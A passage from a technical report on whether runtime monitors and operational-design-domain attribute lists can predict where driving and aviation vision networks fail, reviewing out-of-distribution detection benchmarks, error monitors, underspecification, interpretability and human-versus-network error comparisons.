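Researchers usually compare detectors by fixing the rate of one kind of mistake and reporting the rate of the other. The most common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate, or FPR95. Suppose a test has 1,000 familiar and 200 unfamiliar pictures. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 950 of the familiar pictures, then counts how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. If it accepts 130, the FPR95 is 65%. Lower is better, and random guessing gives about 95%.

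Some benchmarks define FPR95 the other way round. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 190 of the 200 unfamiliar pictures, and the FPR95 is the share of familiar pictures it flags by mistake. The same detector can get quite different results under the two definitions. Another measure, AUROC, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

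Under the first definition, even a detector with an FPR95 of zero rejects 5% of familiar inputs. At ten camera frames a second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. A vehicle would need a far more permissive threshold, at which the detector would miss more unfamiliar inputs than its FPR95 indicates.

### Scores on distant and near inputs

In the driving benchmarks Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan, a detector scores every pixel of a street scene. It should give higher scores to pixels on unknown objects, such as an animal or lost cargo on the road. Like the unusual-object datasets described earlier, these benchmarks test for objects outside the training classes, so a good result would not show how a detector handles a distorted view of an ordinary pedestrian.

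Researchers have compared near and far inputs more systematically with ordinary photographs. The main benchmark is OpenOOD, which is unrelated to ASAM's ODD language OpenODD. *OpenOOD* (2022) originally defined near datasets as those showing new kinds of object in pictures that otherwise resemble the training data, and far datasets as those that also differ clearly in style. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark and compared about 40 methods, none of which was best on every dataset. One of the best for ImageNet was ASH, which trims the values in an inner layer before computing a score from the output.

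More recent detectors use vision-language models to compare an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of other words. They flag the image as unfamiliar if the other words fit better. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for one such detector. The table gives AUROC. CIFAR-100 is a collection of tiny images in 100 classes.

| Detector | Familiar data | Near | Far |
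|---|---|---|---|
| ASH (2023) | ImageNet | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| ASH, with more varied training images (2023) | ImageNet | 82.2% | 96.1% |
| Vision-language (2026) | ImageNet | 84.2% (NINCO dataset) | 96.7% (textures) |
| Maximum softmax (2023) | CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Vision-language (2026) | CIFAR-100 | 84.2% (CIFAR-10) | 99.97% (handwritten digits) |

The vision-language results are for single datasets and the others are averages, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, detectors separate textures and digits from photographs of objects almost perfectly, but do much worse when the unfamiliar pictures also show objects.

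Part of the gap on ImageNet comes from how the datasets were grouped. ImageNet's classes are so diverse that Zhang and colleagues could not decide from content which datasets were near, so they put the ones that were harder for detectors in the near group. For CIFAR-100, they grouped the datasets by content, and the maximum softmax method did slightly better on the near group. *AOE* (2026) reports the same pattern in FPR95, with 54.8% for near datasets and 58.7% for far ones. Human judgments of similarity therefore don't always predict what a detector will confuse, just as word meanings poorly predicted which backgrounds confuse a classifier.

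Some detectors also perform poorly on far inputs. On the far ImageNet datasets, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an average FPR95 of 51% for the maximum softmax method with a ResNet-50. The figures match OpenOOD's, which use the reversed definition of FPR95, so the detector would have to reject about half of the familiar images to flag 95% of these clearly different ones.

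The hardest of the recent tests consists of mislabeled ImageNet pictures. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,597 ImageNet pictures that earlier reviewers could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators examined each one using image searches and language models, and kept 655 that definitely showed something outside all the classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish labeled in ImageNet as an electric ray. Other benchmarks take their unfamiliar pictures from elsewhere, so a detector may detect differences in how people collected them. These 655 pictures came from ImageNet itself, and its original checkers had accepted them as members of a known class.

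Rozumnyi and colleagues combined eight conventional networks with 21 detectors and measured FPR95, the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. The best combination had an FPR95 of 64.4%, and the best detector with a ResNet-50 had one of 80.2%. The study also covered vision-language models, but no combination had an FPR95 below 51%. For one of the strongest networks, FPR95 was 3.8 times as high on these pictures as on NINCO, a dataset that OpenOOD already classes as near the familiar data.

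Similarly, a vehicle's monitor may well accept an electric scooter among bicycles as familiar. The photographs don't show how often such confusions would matter, since a car should brake for a scooter however its software classifies it.

### Detectors that learn the benchmark

Developers often tune a detector on unfamiliar pictures, then test it on other pictures from the same dataset to check that it has not simply memorised the first ones. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, argue that this check is too weak, because the detector may have learned to recognise the dataset. They tuned detectors on several unfamiliar datasets and tested them on another not used for tuning. The table compares the resulting AUROC with that from the usual test, averaged over 11 networks for ImageNet and six network designs for CIFAR-100.

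| What the detector uses | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula, no tuning | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| 13 summary values, tuned | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| All features, tuned | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain from tuning on all features disappeared. On CIFAR-100, the tuned detector did worse than the untuned formula on a new dataset.

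Suppose the unfamiliar pictures are all of caravans, and most of them lie close to "truck" in the network's feature space. A flexible detector can then learn to flag anything close to "truck", which will make it very good at detecting other caravans but no better at detecting a loose horse. In Lee and Kang's experiments, the gap between the two tests depended mainly on whether a detector could identify which class an input was near, and much less on how many adjustable values the detector had. The common practice of choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset caused no measurable inflation.

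Results from OpenOOD v1.5 support the same conclusion, since training on unfamiliar examples helped mainly when the test pictures resembled those examples. If a carmaker tunes a monitor on recordings of fog and cardboard boxes, the monitor may therefore work well mainly for fog and cardboard boxes. The carmaker could have listed both as operating-domain attributes, so the monitor would add little protection against unlisted factors.

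### An unfamiliar input or a wrong output

Windshield blur and poor exposure change how a pedestrian looks without making the pedestrian a new kind of object. To test such cases in OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues added pictures of known classes that were noisy, blurred, in a different artistic style or from a slightly different source. They counted all of these as familiar, reasoning that a blurry dog is still a dog. Most detectors' AUROC on the near ImageNet datasets fell by more than ten points. The maximum softmax method fell from 76.0% to 60.8% because it gave many of the altered pictures high unfamiliarity scores.

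Many of these flags, which Zhang and colleagues treat as mistakes, were presumably on pictures that the classifier got wrong, and those would have been useful warnings for a vehicle. The classifier was right on only 54% of the enlarged set of familiar pictures, compared with 76% of the original set.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes whether an input is unfamiliar from whether the network will err on it, the two questions behind this disagreement. A network can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. The paper defines a network's "model scope" as the set of inputs on which the network is correct, which is close to the competence region in this report.

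A detector can perfectly separate ordinary inputs from unfamiliar ones and still miss classifier errors and reject correct answers. In one example, a classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary test pictures and on 80.4% of the same pictures after moderate brightening. Suppose a detector accepts 1,000 ordinary pictures and rejects all 1,000 brightened versions. It stops 196 errors, but it also rejects 804 correct answers and lets through the 63 errors on ordinary pictures. About a quarter of all the errors get past the detector, and about four out of five rejections are unnecessary.

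Guérin and colleagues repeated this comparison with 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures and two network designs, using the known labels to simulate a perfect detector. When the unfamiliar pictures showed new classes, every rejection was justified because the network had no correct answer to give, but the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. With altered images and adversarial attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct outputs. Judging six real detectors by the errors they caught also changed their ranking. A developer who chooses the detector with the best benchmark score may therefore not get the one that prevents the most errors.

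They conclude that researchers should judge monitors by errors, since errors are easy to count on labelled test sets. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts this standard to study how to choose a monitor's threshold. The argument is convincing for comparing monitors, but it doesn't remove the need to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Researchers hoped these detectors would cover conditions missing from the labelled data, where testers can't count errors.

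### Three monitors on a landing approach

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compare monitors of operating conditions, data and errors in aviation, which has adopted the ODD concept from driving. They trained a small detector to find the runway in simulated pictures from a landing aircraft and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. They counted a picture as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed the box too inaccurately or marked something else, which happened in 20.2% of the pictures.

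The ODD monitor checked only the aircraft's position and angles against the permitted approach, not the picture. The data monitor computed each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (a measure of how varied its pixel values are), and rejected the picture if any value was extreme compared with the training pictures. The error monitor checked values from the detector's last layer before the output and rejected a detection if they fell outside the range typical of correct detections. In the table, the first two columns are shares of all test pictures, and the last is calculated from them.

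| Monitor | Errors rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Errors among rejected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Data | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Error | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

If a monitor rejected pictures at random, the runway detector would have erred on 20% of the rejected pictures. The ODD and data monitors barely exceeded this rate. The detector erred on about 22% of the pictures outside the permitted approach and 20% of those inside it, a difference that could be due to chance. The ODD boundary was therefore almost no help in predicting the network's failures in this test. The comparison is narrow, because the ODD monitor checked only geometry and the simulated weather was always clear. An ODD monitor is also useful for more than predicting errors, since an aircraft far off its approach should not be landing.

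Together, the three monitors stopped 48% of the errors, which Dario and colleagues emphasise as evidence that the monitors complement one another. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the monitors rejected 40.8% of all pictures, and rejecting pictures at random at that rate would have stopped about 41% of the errors.

The second experiment used the same pictures with added blur, fog, noise or brightness. The ODD monitor could not respond to these changes because the aircraft's recorded position and angles were unchanged. With mild noise, the runway detector erred on 31.9% of pictures, and the data monitor stopped all of these errors by rejecting 99.8% of all pictures. With medium "frosted" blur, perhaps the closest of these to a dirty windshield, the detector erred on 38.6% of pictures. The data monitor stopped errors on only 6.0% of all pictures, and the error monitor on 6.2%.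 With both monitors in use, errors on 27.5% of all pictures still went undetected.

Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted pictures because such pictures are rare. That may be reasonable for landing an aircraft, since a pilot can often abandon the landing and try again, but a car whose monitor rejected nearly every frame in slight haze would have to stop on the motorway. Dario and colleagues also conclude that such monitors still reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

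### Several frames, combined monitors and predicted errors

These benchmarks test detectors on single images, whereas a vehicle receives a continuous stream. A vehicle could wait for five flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm, which would take half a second at ten frames a second. This rule would remove nearly all false alarms if the detector's mistakes were independent, because a detector that wrongly flags 5% of frames would wrongly flag five in a row about three times in ten million. But consecutive frames look much alike, so one odd shop front might be wrongly flagged in all five.

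With a sequence of frames, a monitor can also check whether the network's outputs are consistent over time. Dario and colleagues list methods that look for objects that vanish or change class from frame to frame. Such a monitor might have raised an alarm before the Tempe crash, when Uber's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian. It would not help with a pedestrian whom the network never detects, because that pedestrian would neither vanish from the output nor change class.

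Developers can also weigh several monitors together rather than reject every input that any one of them flags. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link, for an automated parking system. The paper traces a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, back to measurable conditions such as fog, rain and lighting. While the car drives, the network combines current values of these conditions with estimates of uncertainty about the perception model and its data to calculate how likely the object detector is to work correctly. This could distinguish a slightly unusual image at noon from an equally unusual one in fog. However, the network's environmental inputs are still named attributes, so an unlisted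 factor can affect the result only through the uncertainty estimates.

The most direct reply to Guérin and colleagues' criticism is to build monitors that predict errors. They suggest that monitors that learn the normal range of a network's inner values should leave out training pictures the network gets wrong. In their tests this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% without noticeably increasing the number of correct outputs rejected. Dario and colleagues used the same idea in their error monitor, which had the highest share of real errors among its rejections. But this monitor depends on the network's inner values, which a corrupted image also distorts. With the strongest noise, the runway detector erred on 81.6% of pictures, and the error monitor stopped errors on only 4.7%.

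Another approach is to train a second network on the first one's recorded failures, for example to recognise when a detector has probably missed a traffic sign. The second network needs labelled recordings for training, so it may miss failures whose causes never appear in them, just as a search for weak slices may.

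## Whether human vocabulary can describe where a network is reliable

Unlike a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, an ODD has to be written in terms people can read. Adding omitted attributes such as windshields, backgrounds and flashing lights can fix an ODD only if the inputs on which a network fails have something in common that people can put into words.

### Attribute sufficiency

Let α be the attribute map, which assigns to each input *x* its attribute combination, such as "night, light rain, motorway". Let *e*(*x*) be 1 if the trained network fails its performance requirement on that input and 0 if it meets it. The attributes are sufficient for this network if every combination *a* has a single error rate *r*(*a*) such that

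$$P_D\big(e(x)=1 \mid \alpha(x)=a\big) = r(a) \quad \text{for every } D \text{ of interest}$$

*D* is a distribution of inputs the vehicle might encounter in use, such as those from one city in winter. Inputs with the same labels must therefore have the same error probability wherever and whenever the vehicle drives.

How strict this requirement is depends on which distributions count. If every conceivable distribution counts, including one that repeats a single image, the network must either succeed on all images with the same labels or fail on all of them. No real network is likely to do that with a short list of attributes. If only one distribution counts, any list is sufficient, even an empty one, because there is nothing to compare. The useful cases are in between, and include new districts, other seasons and different batches of windshields.

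People must also be able to assign the labels without running the network. Otherwise a developer could add the attribute "frames on which the network fails". That would make any list sufficient, but nobody could use it to determine where the vehicle can drive.

### Splitting the variance of errors

Statistics offers a way to measure how much the labels explain. Let *r̄* be the overall error rate and *p*(*a*) the share of frames with combination *a*. For each frame, the difference between the outcome and the overall rate has two parts:

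$$e - \bar r = \big(e - r(a)\big) + \big(r(a) - \bar r\big)$$

Now square both sides and average over all frames. The product of the two parts drops out, because *e* − *r*(*a*) averages zero within each combination. This leaves

$$\bar r(1-\bar r) = \sum_a p(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big)^2 + \sum_a p(a)\,r(a)\,\big(1-r(a)\big)$$

The left side is the total variance of the outcomes. The first sum is the variance between attribute combinations, which the labels explain, and the second is the variance within those combinations.

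Suppose half of the frames are dry, with 2% errors, and half are rainy, with 4%. The overall rate is 3%.

| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.03 × 0.97 | 0.0291 |
| Between dry and rainy | ½ × 0.01² + ½ × 0.01² | 0.0001 |
| Within dry and rainy | ½ × 0.02 × 0.98 + ½ × 0.04 × 0.96 | 0.0290 |

Rain doubles the error rate but explains only about 0.3% of the variance in single outcomes (0.0001 of 0.0291). The remaining 0.0290 is variance within each weather condition, and no method that predicts errors from the weather labels alone can have a mean squared error below that. Predicting a 3% chance of error every time, whatever the weather, already achieves 0.0291.

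The variance split between dry and rainy frames does not show that unlisted factors cause the other 99.7%. Consider two hypothetical fleets with the error rates above. In the first, random sensor noise causes errors on 4% of rainy frames, and those frames share no property that anyone could name. In the second, drops cover part of the lens in a tenth of the rainy frames. The network errs on 31% of the frames with drops and on 1% of the other rainy frames, which also averages 4%. The variance split is the same in both fleets.

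If worn wipers leave drops in half of the rainy frames, the second fleet's error rate in rain rises to 16%, while the first fleet's stays at 4%. The label "rainy" is therefore sufficient for the first fleet but not for the second. Adding an attribute for drops would raise the explained share of the second fleet's original variance to about 14%. Engineers can test whether labels are sufficient by comparing error rates for the same labels across places, seasons and vehicles.

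The explained share is also low because errors are rare. It could reach 100% only if the network always failed or never failed within each combination. In the Berkeley data, the group of sharp pictures contained 76% of a detector's errors by the corrected estimate, yet it explains only about 5% of the variance.

### Patterns that people do not notice

Some patterns that a classifier learns from labelled pictures are too faint for people to notice. Suppose the weighted average brightness of certain pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, is typically 0.51 in pictures of cats and 0.49 in pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in each class. A network that only checks whether this value exceeds 0.50 will be right about 97.7% of the time. But the typical values differ by only 0.02, or about five of 256 brightness levels, which a person would probably not notice in a detailed photograph.

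Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call such patterns useful, non-robust features. A feature *f* is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

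It is robust if some correlation remains after an adversary has made the worst permitted small change δ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks can learn from such features alone. They altered the pixels of a picture of a dog, for example, very slightly until a trained network classified it as a chosen other class, such as cat. They then stored the picture with the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained new networks only on these altered pictures and tested them on ordinary ones. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

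| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog was labeled as the same wrong class, so the visible features pointed to the wrong answer. Random guessing would have scored 10% on CIFAR-10. The faint patterns must therefore contain real information about ordinary pictures, and networks can learn to use it.

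These features are not the only explanation for errors caused by tiny changes. Ilyas and colleagues cite another researcher who built such changes without using them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation based on superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. People may also be able to perceive the patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to manipulated images and scored well above chance on most of them.

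For an ODD, these features matter if something in ordinary driving changes them while the scene looks the same. Strong image compression may do this because it removes faint, fine detail. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, and it tested classifiers on single objects rather than street scenes. Faint patterns also usually help a network find the right answer, so relying on them is not in itself a mistake.

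Another of their experiments suggests that a developer can change which features a network uses. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network to withstand small changes to its input, then built a training set that kept mainly the features that network used. A new network trained on this set in the ordinary way had good accuracy and also withstood small changes. They argue that explanations can't be both understandable to people and faithful to a network as long as the network relies on non-robust features. In their view, developers have to build human preferences into the training. Besides extending the vocabulary, a developer could therefore try to train the network to use features that the vocabulary already describes.

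### Equally accurate networks with different weaknesses

A network's random starting weights can by themselves affect where it fails. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. Networks trained the same way can then have different defects, whereas a spurious correlation that improves test scores should give them all similar defects.

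D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting points. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger dataset, varying only the random start of the final training stage. They then tested the copies on strongly distorted pictures and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and arrangements. The table gives average accuracy and the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

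| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightened | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy varied up to 24 times as much on distorted ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures or on one kind of distortion was of little use in predicting its accuracy on another kind. A developer therefore can't use a list that experts write before training to identify which copy will handle pixelation best.

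The copies in the same table also have much in common. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, far more than the copies differed from one another, so an expert could have listed it as a weakness of all 50. Each copy erred on about 24% of the ordinary pictures, and pairs of copies gave different answers on 16.0%. Two copies' answers differ whenever only one of them is wrong, so each copy can be wrong alone on at most about 8% of the pictures. At least two thirds of each copy's errors were therefore on pictures that the other copy also got wrong.

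A medical example is closer to the comparisons of car cameras. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect an eye disease in photographs of the retina, and the networks again differed only in the random start of the final stage. Their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the networks had nearly identical confidence patterns on the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones on the fifth. The fifth type had only 287 test photographs, but a statistical test suggests that the small number doesn't explain the difference.

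"Camera type" is an ordinary term that anyone could add to a list, so underspecification gives little reason to think that weaknesses are impossible to name. It is, however, a strong reason to retest each network after retraining, even if the ODD and the training data stay the same. Abrecht and colleagues apply this point to driving, where two networks that score equally on their training objective may have completely different weaknesses that are not obvious.

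A test plan organised by ODD attributes would catch only some of these differences. It compares error rates between named groups, which D'Amour and colleagues call a stratified evaluation. They also recommend testing on data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as pictures from a new camera, and making controlled changes to individual inputs, as the image-editing experiments did.

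### New words and longer lists

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for the concepts that machines use. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect a closer look to reveal differences even where a machine appears to have a human concept. Using the human word in such cases encourages researchers to see the concept they hoped to find. A new label such as "pedestrian-like" would remind engineers that a detector's category may include a photograph of a person on a billboard and exclude a man behind an umbrella.

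Their best evidence that people can learn such concepts is an earlier study in which Kim and other researchers extracted unfamiliar patterns of play from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. A similar vocabulary for perception might include a word for a kind of scene that a network tends to get wrong but that people had never grouped together. Testers would have to learn to recognise such scenes by looking at examples, as the grandmasters did.

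Hewitt and colleagues tested their proposal only on language models. They added an invented word to a model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word. Two of the three words they tested conveyed a human concept to the model, such as keeping to a required length. Only the third, which stood for the model's own idea of a good answer, conveyed a concept from the machine to people, which is the direction an ODD would need. The effect was modest and rests on the model's ratings of its own answers, which averaged 3.8 out of 5 when a prompt asked for extremely good answers in this sense and 3.2 when it asked for the opposite.

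Hewitt and colleagues also concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept if the description is long enough, but they object that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. The concession makes their claim weaker than the title suggests, because ODD standards already contain long definitions. A definition such as "lens drops that cover more than 5% of the picture" is awkward but usable.

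Many known gaps in attribute lists can be filled with existing words. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) mentions car brands, wall decorations and pedestrian clothing as changes that can lower a network's accuracy inside its ODD. Adding such attributes divides the existing combinations more finely. This can never reduce the share of variance that the labels explain, but it leaves fewer test frames per combination.

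Safety may not require a complete list either. It needs a limit on the errors that remain, and such a limit doesn't depend on equal error rates within each combination. Let *u* now stand for all unlisted factors together. Even if the network failed on every frame in which one of them occurs,

$$P(\text{error} \mid a) \le P(\text{error} \mid a, \text{not } u) + P(u \mid a)$$

If a detector errs on 0.1% of ordinary rainy frames and unlisted factors occur in at most 0.2% of rainy frames, its total error rate in rain is at most 0.3%, whether or not anyone can name those factors.

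This is the most persuasive argument against demanding a perfect vocabulary, but it leaves the difficulty in the 0.2%. A developer has to know how often unlisted factors occur without knowing what they are, and that frequency may change when the vehicle moves to another district. Abrecht and colleagues accept that finding all the relevant properties of the world is "practically impossible". They point to ISO 21448, which requires developers to confirm that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to keep monitoring vehicles in the field.

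### Naming a network's own features

If researchers could read a network's internal features and name them, they could build a vocabulary from the network itself. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of numbers that a network computes for a patch of an image, here called *v*, and expresses it as a sum of patterns from a learned dictionary:

$$v \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

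The dictionary contains more patterns than *v* has numbers, and ideally only a few of the weights *z* are nonzero for any one patch. Researchers hope each pattern will then stand for one recognisable thing, such as fur or water.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this on 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection. They divided each picture into 16 squares and had a captioning model describe each square. A language model then read the captions from five pictures that strongly activated a pattern, along with the activation strength in each square, and suggested what the pattern represented. The language model then predicted the activations in ten other pictures, using only that suggestion and the new pictures' captions. Each pattern's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations.

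The autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for 89% to 99% of the variance in the networks' internal numbers, but the average naming scores were much lower, from 0.02 to 0.43. For a single pattern, a correlation of 0.43 would mean that the description accounts for about 19% of the variance in its activation. Some patterns scored much higher, such as one that the language model called "water" (0.88 in a related test) and one it called "branches" (0.66).

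Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern with a low score may still have a human meaning, because the captions may have left out the relevant detail. To check that the captions mattered, they shuffled them at random, and the average score in one setup fell from 0.35 to about zero. In a survey, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, but the survey used only 14 pictures, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. Other common measures of interpretability mostly didn't agree with these scores or with one another, so a developer can't yet rely on any single measure.

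Better training may produce features that are easier to name. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparse features into a model of images and text during training, and names each feature after the words that activate it most. It reports that the words and pictures that activate a feature match well in most cases, including features for "dog" and "cat". This supports Ilyas and colleagues' view that understandable features have to come from training. But the strongest examples of a feature can make it seem more coherent than it is. The feature called "British" responded to pictures of currency, buildings and food, while the words that activated it were mostly the names of cities.

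Neither study examined street scenes or compared the named features with the networks' errors. A driving network could have an understandable "person" feature that still fails to respond to a man in a grey raincoat. The name would identify what the network failed to represent, but the ODD would still have to describe when this happens.

### Comparing the errors of networks and people

A different hope is that larger models will come to see more as people do. People could then predict a network's failures by judging what is hard to see, and ordinary terms such as "dense fog" would capture most of them. Comparing accuracy can't test this, because two observers who are both right 90% of the time may make completely different errors. Researchers therefore use error consistency:

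$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is how often two observers agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is how often they would agree by chance. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.5, and 55% of each observer's errors are on pictures the other also gets wrong.

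*LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted pictures, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for modern vision models compared with people. If a model and a person were each 90% accurate, they would share between about a quarter and half of their errors.

Some newer models come closer to making the same errors as people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes of objects that ten people had also classified. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, only four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were as consistent with people in their errors as people were with one another. The median for the other 30 was 78% of the consistency between people. More accurate models tended to make somewhat more humanlike errors, but the rank correlation was only 0.38.

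These results show that a model can match people's pattern of errors on at least one task, which weakens any claim that machine vision must remain alien. They don't show that higher accuracy is enough, since several other models were as accurate as those four but made less humanlike errors. Models that grouped colours as people do also didn't always group objects as people do. Eighty pictures is a small number for measuring error consistency, which *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) warns is noisy and can require hundreds of trials per condition. That study gives some support to the argument from scale, because the amount of training data and computation explained its models' results better than their design did.

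Some differences persist even in models that describe whole scenes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compared a decade of such models with people and found one type of error that remained significant in recent models. It suggests that these models sometimes rely on different parts of a picture than people do, so a correct description may depend on background details that a person would ignore.

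The most relevant comparison for driving concerns distance. In *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) asked more than 1,500 people to estimate the distance to marked points in 652 street scenes from the KITTI dataset, and gave the same images to 69 networks that estimate distance from a single image. They then adjusted for scale and for the true distances, and compared the remaining errors. The errors of two groups of people had a correlation of 0.94. Most networks' errors showed some similarity to people's, but always much less than the two groups showed to each other.

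The most accurate networks were not the most humanlike, which is evidence against the argument from scale's suggestion that accurate networks converge on human vision. Their errors also resembled one another's despite differences in design and training, which is evidence against a strong reading of underspecification, since that suggests they would fail in unrelated ways. The pattern was weak in indoor scenes, so it may depend on the kind of place. Small errors in distance are also a different kind of failure from missing a pedestrian. If pedestrian detectors do behave similarly, developers could compile a useful common list of difficult conditions from the failures of existing networks, but people's sense of what is hard to see would be a poor guide to which conditions to include.

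## Experts' longer lists of what can go wrong in an image

People may be poor at guessing which images a network will get wrong, but engineers still have to decide what to record and test. Several groups have proposed lists that go well beyond the standard ODD taxonomy, with entries for how objects look, how light travels and how a camera records the scene. A longer list is worth the extra work if it helps engineers find failures they would miss with the shorter one, but few of these groups have tested whether theirs does.

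### What engineers report

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) held seven interviews with a total of 19 people at five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. The participants included product owners, test engineers, data scientists and safety engineers. ODDs came up in every interview.

Participants described the ODD as a guide to collecting data. Engineers can sort camera recordings by its attributes to see which conditions are missing, and collect more data where the network does badly, such as at night or in snow. Collecting this data is difficult even for attributes in the ODD. One participant said that images with animals are hard to collect, so engineers have to search their recordings for them.

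The participants had problems that the standard attributes didn't cover. One asked, "Have I covered not just enough children, but also enough variety of children?" but didn't know whether to divide the cases by the child's size in the image, by the surroundings or by something else. Another, who worked on image quality, could set measurable requirements for sharpness but found that a network's performance didn't vary linearly with it. These engineers were already looking for object-level and image-level descriptors but had no agreed set to use.

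The study is good evidence of what engineers find difficult, but not of what makes networks fail. Habibullah and colleagues recruited participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through their own contacts, and participants could not give target figures for confidentiality reasons. The interviews took place before ISO 34503 appeared, although participants already mentioned PAS 1883. An earlier case study led by Heyn found several problems with how companies wrote ODDs, including ambiguity, missing documentation and too little involvement of the developers of the driving functions, none of which a longer list would solve.

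### Guide words for a camera image

The longest list comes from HAZOP, or hazard and operability analysis. The method dates from the 1970s and is widely used in the process industries, according to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016). In a chemical plant, engineers might take the flow through a pipe, combine it with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse", and work out what would happen in each case.

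In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to computer vision. They followed light from its source, through a medium such as air, to an object and on to the camera. The camera turns the light into data, and an algorithm extracts information from it. They divided this path into seven "locations", including one for groups of objects, one for the camera's optics and one for its electronics. Across these locations they defined 52 parameters, such as the intensity of a light source or the texture of an object.

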